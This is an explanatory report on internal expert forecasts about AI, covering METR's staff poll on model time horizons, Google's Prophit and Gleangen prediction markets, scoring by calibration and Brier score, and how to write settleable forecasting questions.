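# Internal expert forecasts as a source of probability estimates about AI

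## What an internal forecast is and how forecasts are judged

In late 2025 Nikola Jurkovic polled staff at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, on how capable the best model would be by the end of 2026. He measured capability by METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that an AI model succeeds at half the time. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that the best model's time horizon would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours.

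Both numbers are internal forecasts. An internal forecast is a probability that employees give their organisation for a future event, usually with access to its private information. Organisations gather these probabilities through employee-only betting markets, polls, decision memos, or surveys before a product release. Part of the aim is to learn what employees don't say in meetings. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (2021), by the forecasting group Samotsvety, gives the example of a deadline that staff know to be unrealistic. Samotsvety also warn that a market will usually have negligible impact if it changes no decisions, however accurate it is.

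A public platform is a site that lets anyone forecast and publishes the combined estimate. Metaculus collects probabilities and scores them, Manifold runs markets with play money, and Polymarket and Kalshi take bets in real money. Bets on one OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million when Drew wrote *When Will We Reach AGI*.

An outside panel is a selected group of forecasters or experts who do not work for the organisation. A research body surveys them, or the organisation hires them. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) estimated the longest 80% time horizon a model would reach by the end of 2026, meaning the length of task it completes four times in five. The three groups' medians were 3.4, 3 and 3.5 hours respectively.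 These figures cannot be compared directly with the METR staff's much higher ones, which were for a lower success rate and therefore a longer horizon.

Whether a forecast is internal depends on who makes it. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) describes 111 questions on AI progress that Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. Open Philanthropy chose the topic and paid, but the forecasts were public because members of the public made them on Metaculus.

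Forecasts in one category can also influence forecasts in another. By mid-December 2025, someone had pasted the METR staff poll into the comments under *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, a Manifold market on the same measure. Traders could read the staff's numbers before betting, so a later comparison of the staff with that market would not compare two independent sources.

### Who runs internal programmes, and what their staff know

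AI developers are the obvious source of internal forecasts. Google ran an internal prediction market called Prophit in the 2000s, and about 20% of its employees placed bets over three years, according to Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. More recently, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could soon substitute for an entry-level researcher, and based a safety judgement largely on their answers.

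Staff at AI developers know about unreleased models, launch dates and the results of training runs, and can see how much AI already speeds up their own work. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count internal productivity figures and code-commit logs among the most informative evidence about this speed-up. They note that the labs keep these data private.

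Betting scandals give a rough idea of what such knowledge is worth. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and four Polymarket accounts that had bet on a release by 13 December together made over $13,000, The Information reported. Nobody has shown that those accounts belonged to insiders. But in May 2026 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using unpublished search data to bet on the company's "Year in Search" rankings. Mondaq's *DOJ And CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases In Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that he made about $1.2 million, with near-perfect success across many markets. If the allegations are true, he was barely forecasting, because he could see the answer as it developed. Private information helps most when the organisation itself holds or decides the outcome. It is much less clear what it adds to a forecast of, say, how capable everyone's models will be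 in three years.

According to Mondaq, the prosecutors' theory behind the charges is that people who get material private information through a position of trust may not trade on it for personal benefit. OpenAI has fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. An internal programme is one of the few places where an employee can base a probability on a confidential launch date without risking dismissal or prosecution.

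Evaluators such as METR have a different kind of private knowledge. Their staff see test results before publication, and they know how many long tasks the test contains, whether harder ones are coming, and which models are next in the queue. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR may publish results well after a model's release or not measure the model at all. An outsider betting on METR's next result therefore also has to guess what METR will have time to test.

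Funders know their grantees' plans, budgets and private doubts, which gives their staff an advantage on questions about the projects they fund. They may know no more about an unreleased model than a newspaper reader does. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, the organization began recording explicit probabilities in early 2016 to draw out the predictions implicit in its grant decisions and check them later. By August 2023 it had hired someone whose job included running the internal process (Tereick 2024, *New Grantmaking Program*).

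Governments have classified intelligence and, increasingly, their own AI testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Intelligence agencies have for years asked analysts for probabilities on world events, but government bodies have published few of their staff's probabilities about AI.

### What may bend the answers

Many employees of AI companies hold equity, and a belief that the product will soon be very powerful can raise the value of that equity. Sarma and colleagues similarly note that the evidence of AI speeding up AI research comes largely from researchers at the leading labs, who have incentives to emphasise AI's contribution.

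Employees can also have a reason to give low probabilities. A high probability that a model has crossed a danger threshold makes trouble for colleagues who want to release it. In the Anthropic survey, five of the 16 respondents did not at first choose the lowest-risk answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) raises the worry that employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. The same employee might plausibly give too high a probability that AI will soon do research and too low a probability that a current model is dangerous, so it would be a mistake to correct every staff forecast in the same direction.

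Shared beliefs can bias a forecast even when nobody is under pressure, which makes them harder to spot. People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to apply to an organisation that tests for it, and perhaps more likely to get the job. In an earlier and looser poll, Jurkovic found that more than half of METR's employees had a median date before the end of 2030 for AI able to automate 95% of the fully remote jobs of 2023. AI researchers who answered a large 2023 survey gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The gap between these dates doesn't measure bias, because the survey is older and asked about a more demanding level of ability. But averaging a dozen answers cancels only the errors that differ from person to person, so any error that all the employees already shared when they were hired would remain.

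It is unclear how much staff think alike. Sarma and colleagues warn that labs and forecasting communities share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors. But they also observe that people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

People can also misjudge what they have experienced first-hand. In a METR trial that the RAND review describes, experienced software developers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools than without them, but believed that the tools had made them 20% faster. The trial used early-2025 tools, and the speed result may well not hold for current ones. The finding that self-reports can be wrong seems more likely to still apply.

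### Calibration

A single probability can almost never be marked right or wrong, so judging forecasters requires many forecasts. If the time horizon passes 16 hours, the METR staff's 68% will have been on the right side of 50%, but 51% would have been too, and 99% would have looked better.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Open Philanthropy's staff write predictions when they investigate a grant. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives the example of 70% confidence that the grantee will reach its first milestone within a year. Suppose the staff write 200 predictions at 70%. If about 140 come true, they are well calibrated at that level. If only 110 do, they are overconfident, and a reader should treat their "70%" as closer to 55%. If 170 do, they are underconfident.

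Judging calibration requires a fairly large number of predictions. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes ten independent predictions at 70%, five or fewer will come true about 15% of the time by chance.

Well-calibrated forecasts can also be useless. If 60% of all grants reach their first milestone, an employee who writes "60%" on every memo will be well calibrated, but those forecasts won't help anyone choose between two grants.

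### The Brier score

The most common single measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who was certain and wrong every time scores 1.

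*How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto 2022) gives the example of an 80% prediction that the Global Priorities Institute would hire at least two postdocs by 1 July 2022. The forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if that happened and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, sixteen times as bad, if it did not. Someone who always writes 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for competence. An employee who always writes 80% beats that baseline only if more than 65% of the events happen.

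The squaring has a purpose. Suppose a forecaster truly believes that an event has probability q but writes down p. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. But a grant investigator who believes 80% and writes 95% to help get the grant approved worsens the expected score only from 0.16 to 0.1825. That penalty is a mild deterrent if the grant matters to the investigator and nobody looks at the scores for two years.

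The q(1 − q) term also explains why raw scores from different programmes cannot be compared directly. A forecaster who knows that an event's true probability is 95% expects to score 0.0475, while nobody can expect better than 0.25 on a coin toss. An internal programme with an average of 0.15 may be more skilled than a public platform with 0.10 if its questions were harder. A fair comparison requires forecasts on the same questions, made on the same dates. Splitting the score also helps, with one part for calibration and another for how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not.

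### Executives, employees and staff aggregates

Press coverage often groups several different things under "what insiders think", and executives' public predictions get the most attention. According to Sarma and colleagues, leaders at some of the top labs expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can, within one to four years of early 2026. They also quote a 2025 Anthropic statement that powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". That statement gives no probability, so anyone scoring it must first guess how confident the company was. Its audience also includes investors, recruits and regulators. The RAND review notes that the firms making the boldest claims are often the ones investing most, so their forecasts and spending reinforce each other. An executive who makes such a prediction may be sincere and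 may know more than anyone else at the company, but the prediction gives no information about what other employees think.

A single employee's forecast can be much more careful than a staff poll. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), by a METR employee, revises a forecast the employee had published in January for the same measure as the staff poll, the 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. The January forecast had a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. That is close to the staff aggregate, from which Jurkovic inferred a median a little above 20 hours. In February METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66, and the employee raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. Good forecasters update on new evidence in this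 way. But the revised forecast is one person's view and is more recent than the staff poll, so the difference between them doesn't mean that METR contradicted itself.

This report covers only the remaining kind, a recorded aggregate of staff estimates. Several employees answer the same question on a known date, and someone writes down the combined figure before the outcome is known. The METR poll only just meets that description; Jurkovic himself called it very rough. There is no special reason to expect an aggregate to be right, but it records what a group of insiders believed at a particular moment in a form that someone can later score.

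The first question about any such forecast is whether private information improves it. The betting cases suggest that it can greatly improve forecasts of launch dates and unpublished data. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can't be scored yet, and the nearest historical evidence is discouraging. In an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines, cited by Sarma and colleagues, experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. But those experts mostly lacked the inside access that a lab employee has today, so the finding doesn't settle whether such access improves AGI forecasts.

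The other is whether anyone outside can check the number. At Open Philanthropy, the person who made a prediction typically scored it too, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged when it published its results that the scored predictions were not a random sample of all those made. Outsiders did check the Anthropic survey, but under a confidentiality agreement and with Anthropic able to veto publication. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Correspondence with METR revealed that one of the 16 participants had never directly answered that question.

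## Choosing a form: markets, polls, decision memos and hired panels

An organisation that wants a probability from its staff can open an internal market, poll them, or ask whoever writes a decision memo to include an estimate. It can also hire an outside panel and show it confidential material under a non-disclosure agreement. Suppose an AI developer wants to know whether a model will be ready by the end of March. A market gives a price that can move with every trade until the question closes. A poll gives a dozen or so separate answers, all from the same week. A memo gives one number, usually from the person asking for approval. A hired panel has no stake in the launch and may explain its reasoning, but it knows only what is public and what the developer has told it.

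Markets usually take the most people and work. Much of what outsiders know about running one comes from Google, which has done it twice.

### Prophit

Google opened Prophit, an internal prediction market, to its employees in April 2005. Bo Cowgill, now an economist at Columbia University, had proposed it on a company message board, and several engineers offered to help. Google then let staff spend a fifth of their working hours on experiments. Prophit's markets covered more than 60% of Google's quarterly objectives, such as how many users Gmail would have. Google gave out $10,000 in prizes each quarter and displayed the prices on its intranet home page. A third of the markets were for fun, including one on the quality of a new Star Wars film. Dan Schwarz, who later ran Google's second market, describes both in Asterisk.

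Cowgill remembers one occasion when the market seems to have changed what executives did. Google had listed hiring a senior executive among its objectives for six quarters in a row. Prophit's traders gave a very low probability that the company would do it on time. Another executive joked about this at a company-wide meeting, and the leadership then "made some hard decisions" and completed the hire. Presumably many people had already guessed that the hire would be late, and the market let them say so without telling an executive in person.

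Prophit's prices were fairly accurate, though somewhat optimistic about Google's own prospects, so bad forecasting doesn't explain why it closed. Google had built the employee market as a trial version of a public product, and US gambling law, which varied by state, was an obstacle to launching it. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft jointly asked the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal derivatives regulator, to legalise such markets. Cowgill and a colleague, Ilya Kirnos, went to Washington in March 2010 to argue for the proposal. By then many people blamed the financial crisis on lax oversight of new financial products, and in July Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened financial regulation.

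With no public launch expected, the team struggled to get engineers. Most of the founders moved on, and Kirnos kept the markets running until the last ones paid out in mid-2011. In 2012, Cowgill wrote to the group that they should have treated the internal market as a product in its own right. An earlier Google post, *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (Schwarz and Taylor, 2021), dates Prophit to 2005–2007, but the Asterisk history is much more detailed.

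Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* quotes Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, as saying that securities law often made the questions on which Google most wanted probabilities too sensitive to ask. If a small group knows about a planned acquisition and the company opens a market on whether it will go through, every employee who looks at the price becomes an insider. A private poll of the people who already know avoids this problem, because nobody else has to see the result.

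### Waymo and Gleangen

Schwarz dug out Prophit's old code and emails and wanted to try again, this time with a market designed from the start to influence decisions. He first tried at Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google. It had about 1,000 employees, and its engineers disagreed widely about which projects would make the cars safer. Schwarz built a prototype where the engineers forecast his team's safety metrics. He showed the results to every senior manager who would meet him, but none backed the project. One vice-president said the forecasts would help communicate the metrics across the company, but then said his own division's goal was to restrict such information.

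A market is hard to run if traders cannot see the figures they are forecasting. In 2005, all Google employees could look up the number of Gmail users, but at Waymo, divisions differed in their access to the safety data and in how they defined their measures. An AI developer that limits knowledge of an unreleased model to a small team would have the same problem, because a company-wide market on that model would mostly collect guesses from people who had never used it.

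Schwarz returned to Google and launched its second market, Gleangen, in April 2020, a month after the pandemic sent everyone home. Employees wanted to know when offices would reopen and when vaccines would arrive, and thousands bet on the answers. Participants can enter a range and a level of confidence, which the software converts into offers to buy and sell and matches with other people's offers. They can also click to say that the current consensus is too high or too low. Anyone at Google can propose a question, but moderators review every proposal because most people are bad at writing questions that can be settled objectively.

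By December 2021, Schwarz and Taylor had reported more than 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 employees. By late 2022, 15,000 people had placed bets. That was ten times as many as had used Prophit, but a smaller share of the company, at about 8% compared with Prophit's 20%.

Schwarz did this work unpaid, on top of another job. Over 18 months he wrote, bet on and settled more than a thousand markets about Google's main businesses. He also spent one weekend hanging flyers in office bathrooms. None of his three managers during those 18 months approved him spending a day a week on Gleangen, although company policy still allowed it. He began working on it full time only in early 2022.

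Gleangen was popular, but the Google employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten around the end of 2021 saw no evidence that executives paid much attention to it when making decisions. Its most popular use was by employees trying to work out when they would have to return to the office.

Schwarz found one group of managers who already wanted numerical forecasts. Google's supply-chain teams predicted how many computers and how much power and land its data centres would need. A forecast that was too high could waste hundreds of millions of dollars, and one that was too low could leave products such as its advertising business short of capacity. Most of the managers accepted that Gleangen would make the forecasts more accurate, but it wasn't adopted. Their bosses rewarded them for a process that was transparent, easy to adjust and compatible with other systems, and they had little to gain from better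 accuracy. The existing process also helped to settle which parts of Google got scarce capacity, and a market price might have disrupted that.

### The contest on language models

In 2022 Schwarz met the leaders of the team behind LaMDA, then Google's main language model, and together they designed a forecasting contest with a prize budget. Some questions were about technical milestones, such as how many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) the next LaMDA would have. Others were about when Google would add language models to its products, such as whether Gmail would have one by spring 2023.

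Six months into the contest, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google's leadership scrambled to respond. Asterisk reports that most employees close to language models were much less surprised than management. Google had a running market, prize money and staff who understood the technology, but still failed to warn its leaders. Schwarz blames the contest's questions, which were about Gmail and LaMDA, when executives needed to know whether Microsoft would put a language model into Outlook and how large OpenAI's next model would be.

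He concludes more generally that a low forecast about a company's own project embarrasses someone, and that acting on it means dealing with that person's manager. Forecasts about a competitor cause almost none of this trouble.

Google's staff had private information about LaMDA but presumably very little about OpenAI's plans. They would have forecast OpenAI's next model as well-informed outsiders, and might not have done better than forecasters on a public platform given the same question. Their expertise might still have helped, since people who had used LaMDA every day could probably judge what a rival's model would soon be able to do. Schwarz says only that it is "conceivable" that executives would have consulted such forecasts.

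Gleangen survived. It joined Google's behavioural economics team soon after the contest began, and in August 2024 the team was still trying to make it useful to senior management. It also provides human forecasts against which to test AI, a use nobody planned for Prophit. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024), by Sarah Pratt of DeepMind and members of the Gleangen team, compared the market's forecasts with those of PaLM 2, a Google language model. In its simplest set-up, PaLM 2 seemed to do well at first, but probably only because it tended to give low probabilities.

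### Should most firms run a market?

In October 2021 Samotsvety advised Upstart, an AI lending company, against adopting an internal prediction market. They had found more than 25 large organisations that had tried one, including Ford, Intel and Siemens, and most had given up after a short trial. Academic papers about these trials were generally positive. Samotsvety thought the papers gave a distorted picture, because academics have an incentive to present their subject as promising and seldom write up why they moved on to something else. Hewlett-Packard's market, for example, beat the company's own forecasts of printer sales, but seems to have ended when the company's collaboration with academics ended.

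Samotsvety were much more confident that prediction markets fail to catch on within companies than they were about why. One possible reason is the cost of employees' time. If 20 employees paid $50 to $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a market, it costs $1,000 to $40,000 in wages. They estimated the wage cost of Google's first market as a whole at $50,000 to $15 million, with a best guess of $1.5 million. Software is less of an obstacle than it used to be. Google's *Arithmancer*, an archived application designed and tested as an internal corporate market, is free to download.

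Questions cost more, because someone has to write and settle each one. Meta closed Forecast, a public prediction app, in 2022 after two years. NPR's *Meta plans to release AI-powered prediction market app, documents show* (2026) cites internal documents that attribute the closure to the cost of writing and managing questions by hand. Meta plans a replacement app in which a language model will write and settle the questions. Employees are already betting on it with play money, according to TechSpot's *Meta employees are now testing Zuckerberg's prediction-market app* (2026). Like the early Prophit, this is a product trial, and it doesn't show that Meta wants its employees' forecasts.

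Samotsvety point out that employees like betting on outside events, which tend to matter less to the firm. A market on a deadline matters more, but it can undermine the manager in charge, and a low price may make people give up on meeting it. The pool of traders is also small, and few of them are used to thinking in probabilities, so overconfident traders can distort prices until they run out of play money. Samotsvety also cite a review of experimental markets which found that they take in public information much better than private information, which is a problem because private information is the main reason to ask employees.

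Office politics may also work against markets. The economist Robin Hanson, who built what was probably the first corporate market in 1990, argues that markets fail because they take away the excuses people rely on when a project goes wrong. Nuño Sempere, who co-wrote the Samotsvety report, was less convinced. He argued that firms happily buy software that forecasts sales, so markets more likely fail because they take too much work and don't perform well enough. Google's experience partly supports both explanations. The Waymo vice-president wanted to control who knew what, which fits Hanson's account. The supply-chain managers mostly believed the forecasts were accurate but had other priorities, although the fight over scarce data-centre capacity was also political.

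Sempere added that if markets were worth the trouble, companies like Google and Microsoft would already be using them. Google's market, Gleangen, had been open for 18 months by then, but executives were apparently ignoring it, so its existence only slightly weakens his argument.

The three authors gave somewhat different advice. Sempere opposed a market and preferred simple polls in which software converts each person's probability into a bet. Misha Yagudin opposed a company-wide market but thought a small one, or preferably a forecasting competition, might work for engineering teams that already estimate how long their tasks will take. Eli Lifland suggested starting with whatever takes the least employee time and is least likely to hurt morale, and adding a small market on harmless questions only if that goes well. He would leave questions about project deadlines until last.

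Schwarz, writing three years later, agreed with Samotsvety that a market's information has to be worth more than the market costs. He thought this was achievable if organisers ran questions about competitors and treated managers as customers. The second idea came from Cowgill, who told him that they should have sold Prophit to decision-makers the way a firm sells business software, with a lot of consulting for each client. This is the stronger part of Schwarz's case, since he had tried division after division at Google and admits that he never properly worked out what the managers needed. An organiser who first asks a manager which decision is coming up, and what number would change it, can avoid building a market for 15,000 people that doesn't meet managers' needs.

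The advice about competitors has aged less well, partly because of AI. In *Behind the scenes*, a later interview, Schwarz told Collier that the value of prediction markets is falling fast because people can now get a pretty good answer by asking a chatbot. He was talking about public markets, but the same reasoning applies to an internal market on competitors, since a language model can draw on much of the public information about a rival. It has no access to what a company's employees know unless someone provides it. If Schwarz is right about chatbots, the questions he found hardest to sell inside Google may be the ones still worth asking staff.

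### Anthropic's market and the government programmes

At Manifold's 2024 Manifest conference, Keri Warr of Anthropic's technical staff announced that the company had launched an internal market with a "focus on decision-makers". That focus resembles Cowgill's advice. Little information about the market has come out since. Kubinec's December 2025 newsletter, *Prediction markets*, cites a report by The Information that Google and Anthropic have both built markets where employees bet fake money on questions such as when a team will finish a project.

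No accuracy figures for Anthropic's market are public, and Anthropic has apparently not published the number of traders or an example of a decision that the market changed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the market has avoided Gleangen's problems. A survey was probably a better choice than a market for the safety judgement on Claude Opus 4.6, because nothing would clearly settle the threshold question within a few months, and traders are reluctant to bet on questions that may never pay out.

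Secrecy is easier for intelligence agencies because their forecasters already have security clearance. The US Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which opened in 2010 and has since closed, let cleared staff from different agencies forecast world events on a classified network. The UK government's Cosmic Bazaar, launched in 2020, is a forecasting tournament in which officials enter probabilities directly instead of trading. More than a thousand people from across government took part in its first year.

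### Polls and memos

A staff poll can work with very few people, as METR's did with about a dozen. In a market, someone has to disagree with the current price and find a counterparty, unless the organiser provides an automated one. Small markets at Hewlett-Packard and Siemens worked with between 20 and 60 traders, but both firms subsidised the betting with real money. In a poll, everyone gives a number even if they all agree, and the organiser can see how much the answers differ. A market price alone doesn't show this. For example, a price of 50% may mean that most traders are unsure, or that they are split between two confident groups with opposing views.

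The main drawback of a poll is that it goes out of date. Market prices can change within hours of a failed training run, but poll results stay the same until someone sends the poll out again. Respondents who expect no reward or later scrutiny also may not think very hard.

For important questions, Samotsvety suggest the Delphi method, which is a poll in several rounds. Participants write down their probabilities and reasons without knowing who else is taking part. They then read the others' answers, or a summary of them, and revise their forecasts. This stops the most confident or talkative people from dominating, as they often do in a meeting. It takes longer than a single poll, perhaps an hour or two per person, but that is still a small amount of time if a lot depends on the decision.

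Putting a forecast in a decision memo takes even less effort. At Open Philanthropy, for example, the memo's writer adds a probability, a date and a description of what would count as success, which takes a few minutes once people are used to it. Lifland thought that routinely justifying decisions with explicit predictions, and inviting colleagues to comment on them, might provide much of the value of a market with less risk.

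A decision memo also avoids the problem that Gleangen failed to overcome, which was persuading managers to look at the forecasts, because the manager has to approve the document that contains the forecast. However, the memo writer usually wants the approval, which may bias the estimate, and there are no other estimates to average out one person's errors. A sensible precaution is to have a colleague write down a second probability before reading the first. If the two are far apart, the manager can ask about the difference.

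### Hiring outsiders

An outside panel makes most sense when staff have too much at stake to answer freely, or when they know little more than anyone else. Samotsvety considered outside forecasters and public platforms better than an internal market for any question that doesn't need much context. Samotsvety sells forecasts, so it had a financial interest in the comparison.

In 2021, a tournament or a set of questions on Metaculus cost about $1,000 to $5,000, and a single question on Polymarket needed $500 to $3,000 in subsidies to attract traders. Both platforms are public, so neither suits confidential questions. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, could keep its forecasts confidential and was the most consistent in quality, but it was much more expensive than Metaculus. Smaller consultancies charged less but could take on less work. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting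 Agenda*, estimated that hiring a superforecaster team costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks.

Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI hired forecasters to predict whether the way it launched the model would speed up the race between AI developers. According to the GPT-4 system card, the model's safety document, the forecasters expected that waiting another six months and publicising the launch more quietly would each reduce this risk. OpenAI published that forecast on the day it released GPT-4, so it had evidently decided against the delay. A staff poll on the same question would have been hard to interpret, because staff would have been forecasting the harm done by their own product launch.

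Google DeepMind also used outside forecasters, but for a different purpose, in a 2024 paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues on testing models for dangerous capabilities. The forecasters predicted how future models would perform on the tests. The researchers already had results for current models and needed some idea of how soon worrying results would appear.

A hired panel can see private material under a confidentiality agreement, but somebody still has to choose and explain that material. If the staff who prepare the briefing want to launch, they can pass their optimism on to the panel through what they include. The panel also cannot know what to ask for, whereas an employee who has watched three deadlines slip will doubt the fourth without being briefed.

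AI forecasters are now a cheaper alternative to hired panels. Alexander reports that they equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, and that general-purpose chatbots are about six months behind the specialised systems. It is still unclear how well AI handles conditional questions, which ask how one event would change the chance of another, as OpenAI's question about delaying GPT-4 did. A buyer might therefore use an AI forecaster for ordinary public questions and a human panel for conditional ones. Human forecasts on conditional questions are also difficult to score, though, because nobody can check what would have happened if OpenAI had delayed GPT-4.

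The table gives a reasonable starting choice for each purpose. Its figures for people and time are rough. An organisation with an unusually open culture could get more from a market than most organisations would.

| Purpose | Form | People needed | Main cost | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow many short-term questions that all staff may see, such as delivery dates | Internal market | At least 20 to 60 active traders, plus someone to write and settle questions | Staff time, prizes and constant upkeep | A price that changes as news arrives |
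| Get a judgement that depends on confidential knowledge | Staff poll, in several rounds if the stakes are high | About ten or more people who already have access | Minutes each, or an hour or two with several rounds | An average and a spread of views on one date |
| Improve a particular decision, such as a grant or a product launch | Forecast in the decision memo | The author and preferably one colleague | A few minutes per memo | A probability that the decision-maker will see |
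| Check a question on which staff have a strong interest in the answer | Outside panel under confidentiality | A small team of experienced forecasters | Thousands of dollars, several weeks and a careful briefing | Independent probabilities, often with reasons |
| Anticipate a competitor's next move | AI forecaster or public platform first, then a poll of staff who know the technology | Few or none to begin with | Low for AI, or $1,000 to $5,000 for a set of Metaculus questions at 2021 prices | An outside estimate to compare with staff opinion |

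## Writing questions that staff can answer and someone can settle

A usable forecasting question has an event, a threshold, a date and a source that settles it. It also needs a rule for what happens if the measure changes and a named person who makes the final decision. The METR staff poll on time horizons is a good example because a result METR published about five months later showed where the question was too loose.

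Nikola Jurkovic ran the poll in late 2025 on Fatebook, a website for recording predictions. He asked what the 50% time horizon would be by the end of 2026, "conditional on METR reporting something analogous to today's time horizon metric". About half the respondents were technical researchers. Jurkovic thought the respondents as a group were close to representative of METR's staff, though perhaps a little more likely to expect fast progress.

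### The event and the threshold

Jurkovic's question is about the 50% time horizon passing a certain number of hours, which only makes sense with METR's definition attached. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can mark. Real work gives very different numbers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes some adjustments and estimates that AI models complete 80% of tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Projections based on METR's measure are 33 times longer at the same success rate. If Jurkovic had asked only how long a task AI could complete, either number might have settled the question.

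A good threshold divides staff opinion and falls within the range that can be measured. Thresholds of 16 and 32 hours divided opinion well, with average probabilities of 68% and 29%, but METR could not then measure that far properly. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people 8 hours or less. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks that a model fails as well as some that it solves. Once a model solves many of the hardest tasks, its upper limit is hard to find. An 8-hour threshold would have been much easier to settle, but most staff would probably have given it a probability above 90%, so their answers would have revealed little.

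The question also has to specify which number counts, because METR gives a central estimate with a confidence interval around it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR measured the model at 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, with an upper limit of over 20 hours that METR attributed to noise. Nobody would seriously claim that this result passed 16 hours. The case is less clear for Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval of 5 to 66 hours contained both of Jurkovic's thresholds.

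### The date

Questions about measurements usually need two deadlines, one for the model's release and one for the publication of the result. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* covered models released by 28 February and used whatever METR had reported by 30 April. METR takes at least one to two weeks to test a model, and results for some models take much longer. In early September 2026, METR's tracker still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

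Jurkovic's "by EOY 2026" could refer to either date, and the difference is large when progress is fast. If the best time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 41% in two months. A respondent who expects 22 hours from models released by the end of December should expect only about 16 hours from models released by the end of October, which may be the last ones METR has time to test before the new year.

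### A changed measure, and who decides

METR's measure changed soon after the poll. *METR Time Horizons* describes the January 2026 release of Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. The correction lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12, according to tdko, a forum commenter. The same proportional correction would lower an 18-hour estimate to just under 15 hours, changing the answer to the 16-hour question from "yes" to "no".

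Outside analysis has since shown how much the time horizon estimates depend on the method. METR estimates how long each task takes people by averaging the times of those who succeeded at it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also took failed attempts into account, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. That would put Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly 15 to 18 hours, a range that includes the threshold. If the human times were systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another, a horizon could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A question about the doubling time would therefore have been safer to settle, although fewer people would have found it easy to answer.

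If a measure changes, a question writer can continue with the new version, insist on the old one or cancel the question. *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* sensibly says the market may be cancelled if METR stops publishing a headline result and its new tests are too different to compare with the old ones. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* has no such rule, and one trader commented that the outcome might depend on the method METR announced for longer tasks. Jurkovic's rule relied on the word "analogous", which is reasonable, but someone has to judge what is analogous. It is best to name that person before anyone forecasts. It shouldn't be one of the forecasters, because their judgement could decide whether their own forecast was right.

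### Getting a median from two thresholds

Staff often find it easier to give a probability for a threshold than to describe a whole range of outcomes. Two thresholds are enough for a rough median. Going from 16 to 32 hours is one doubling, and over that doubling the average probability falls by 39 points, from 68% to 29%. It reaches 50% after falling 18 points, which is 18/39 of the way. The implied median is therefore

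16 × 2^(18/39) ≈ 22 hours

Counting in doublings suits a quantity that has grown exponentially. Interpolating evenly in hours would give a slightly higher answer, about 23. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) offers some support for the doubling scale. Fithian found that tasks get harder for AI at a fairly steady rate with each doubling of the time humans need, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly changes.

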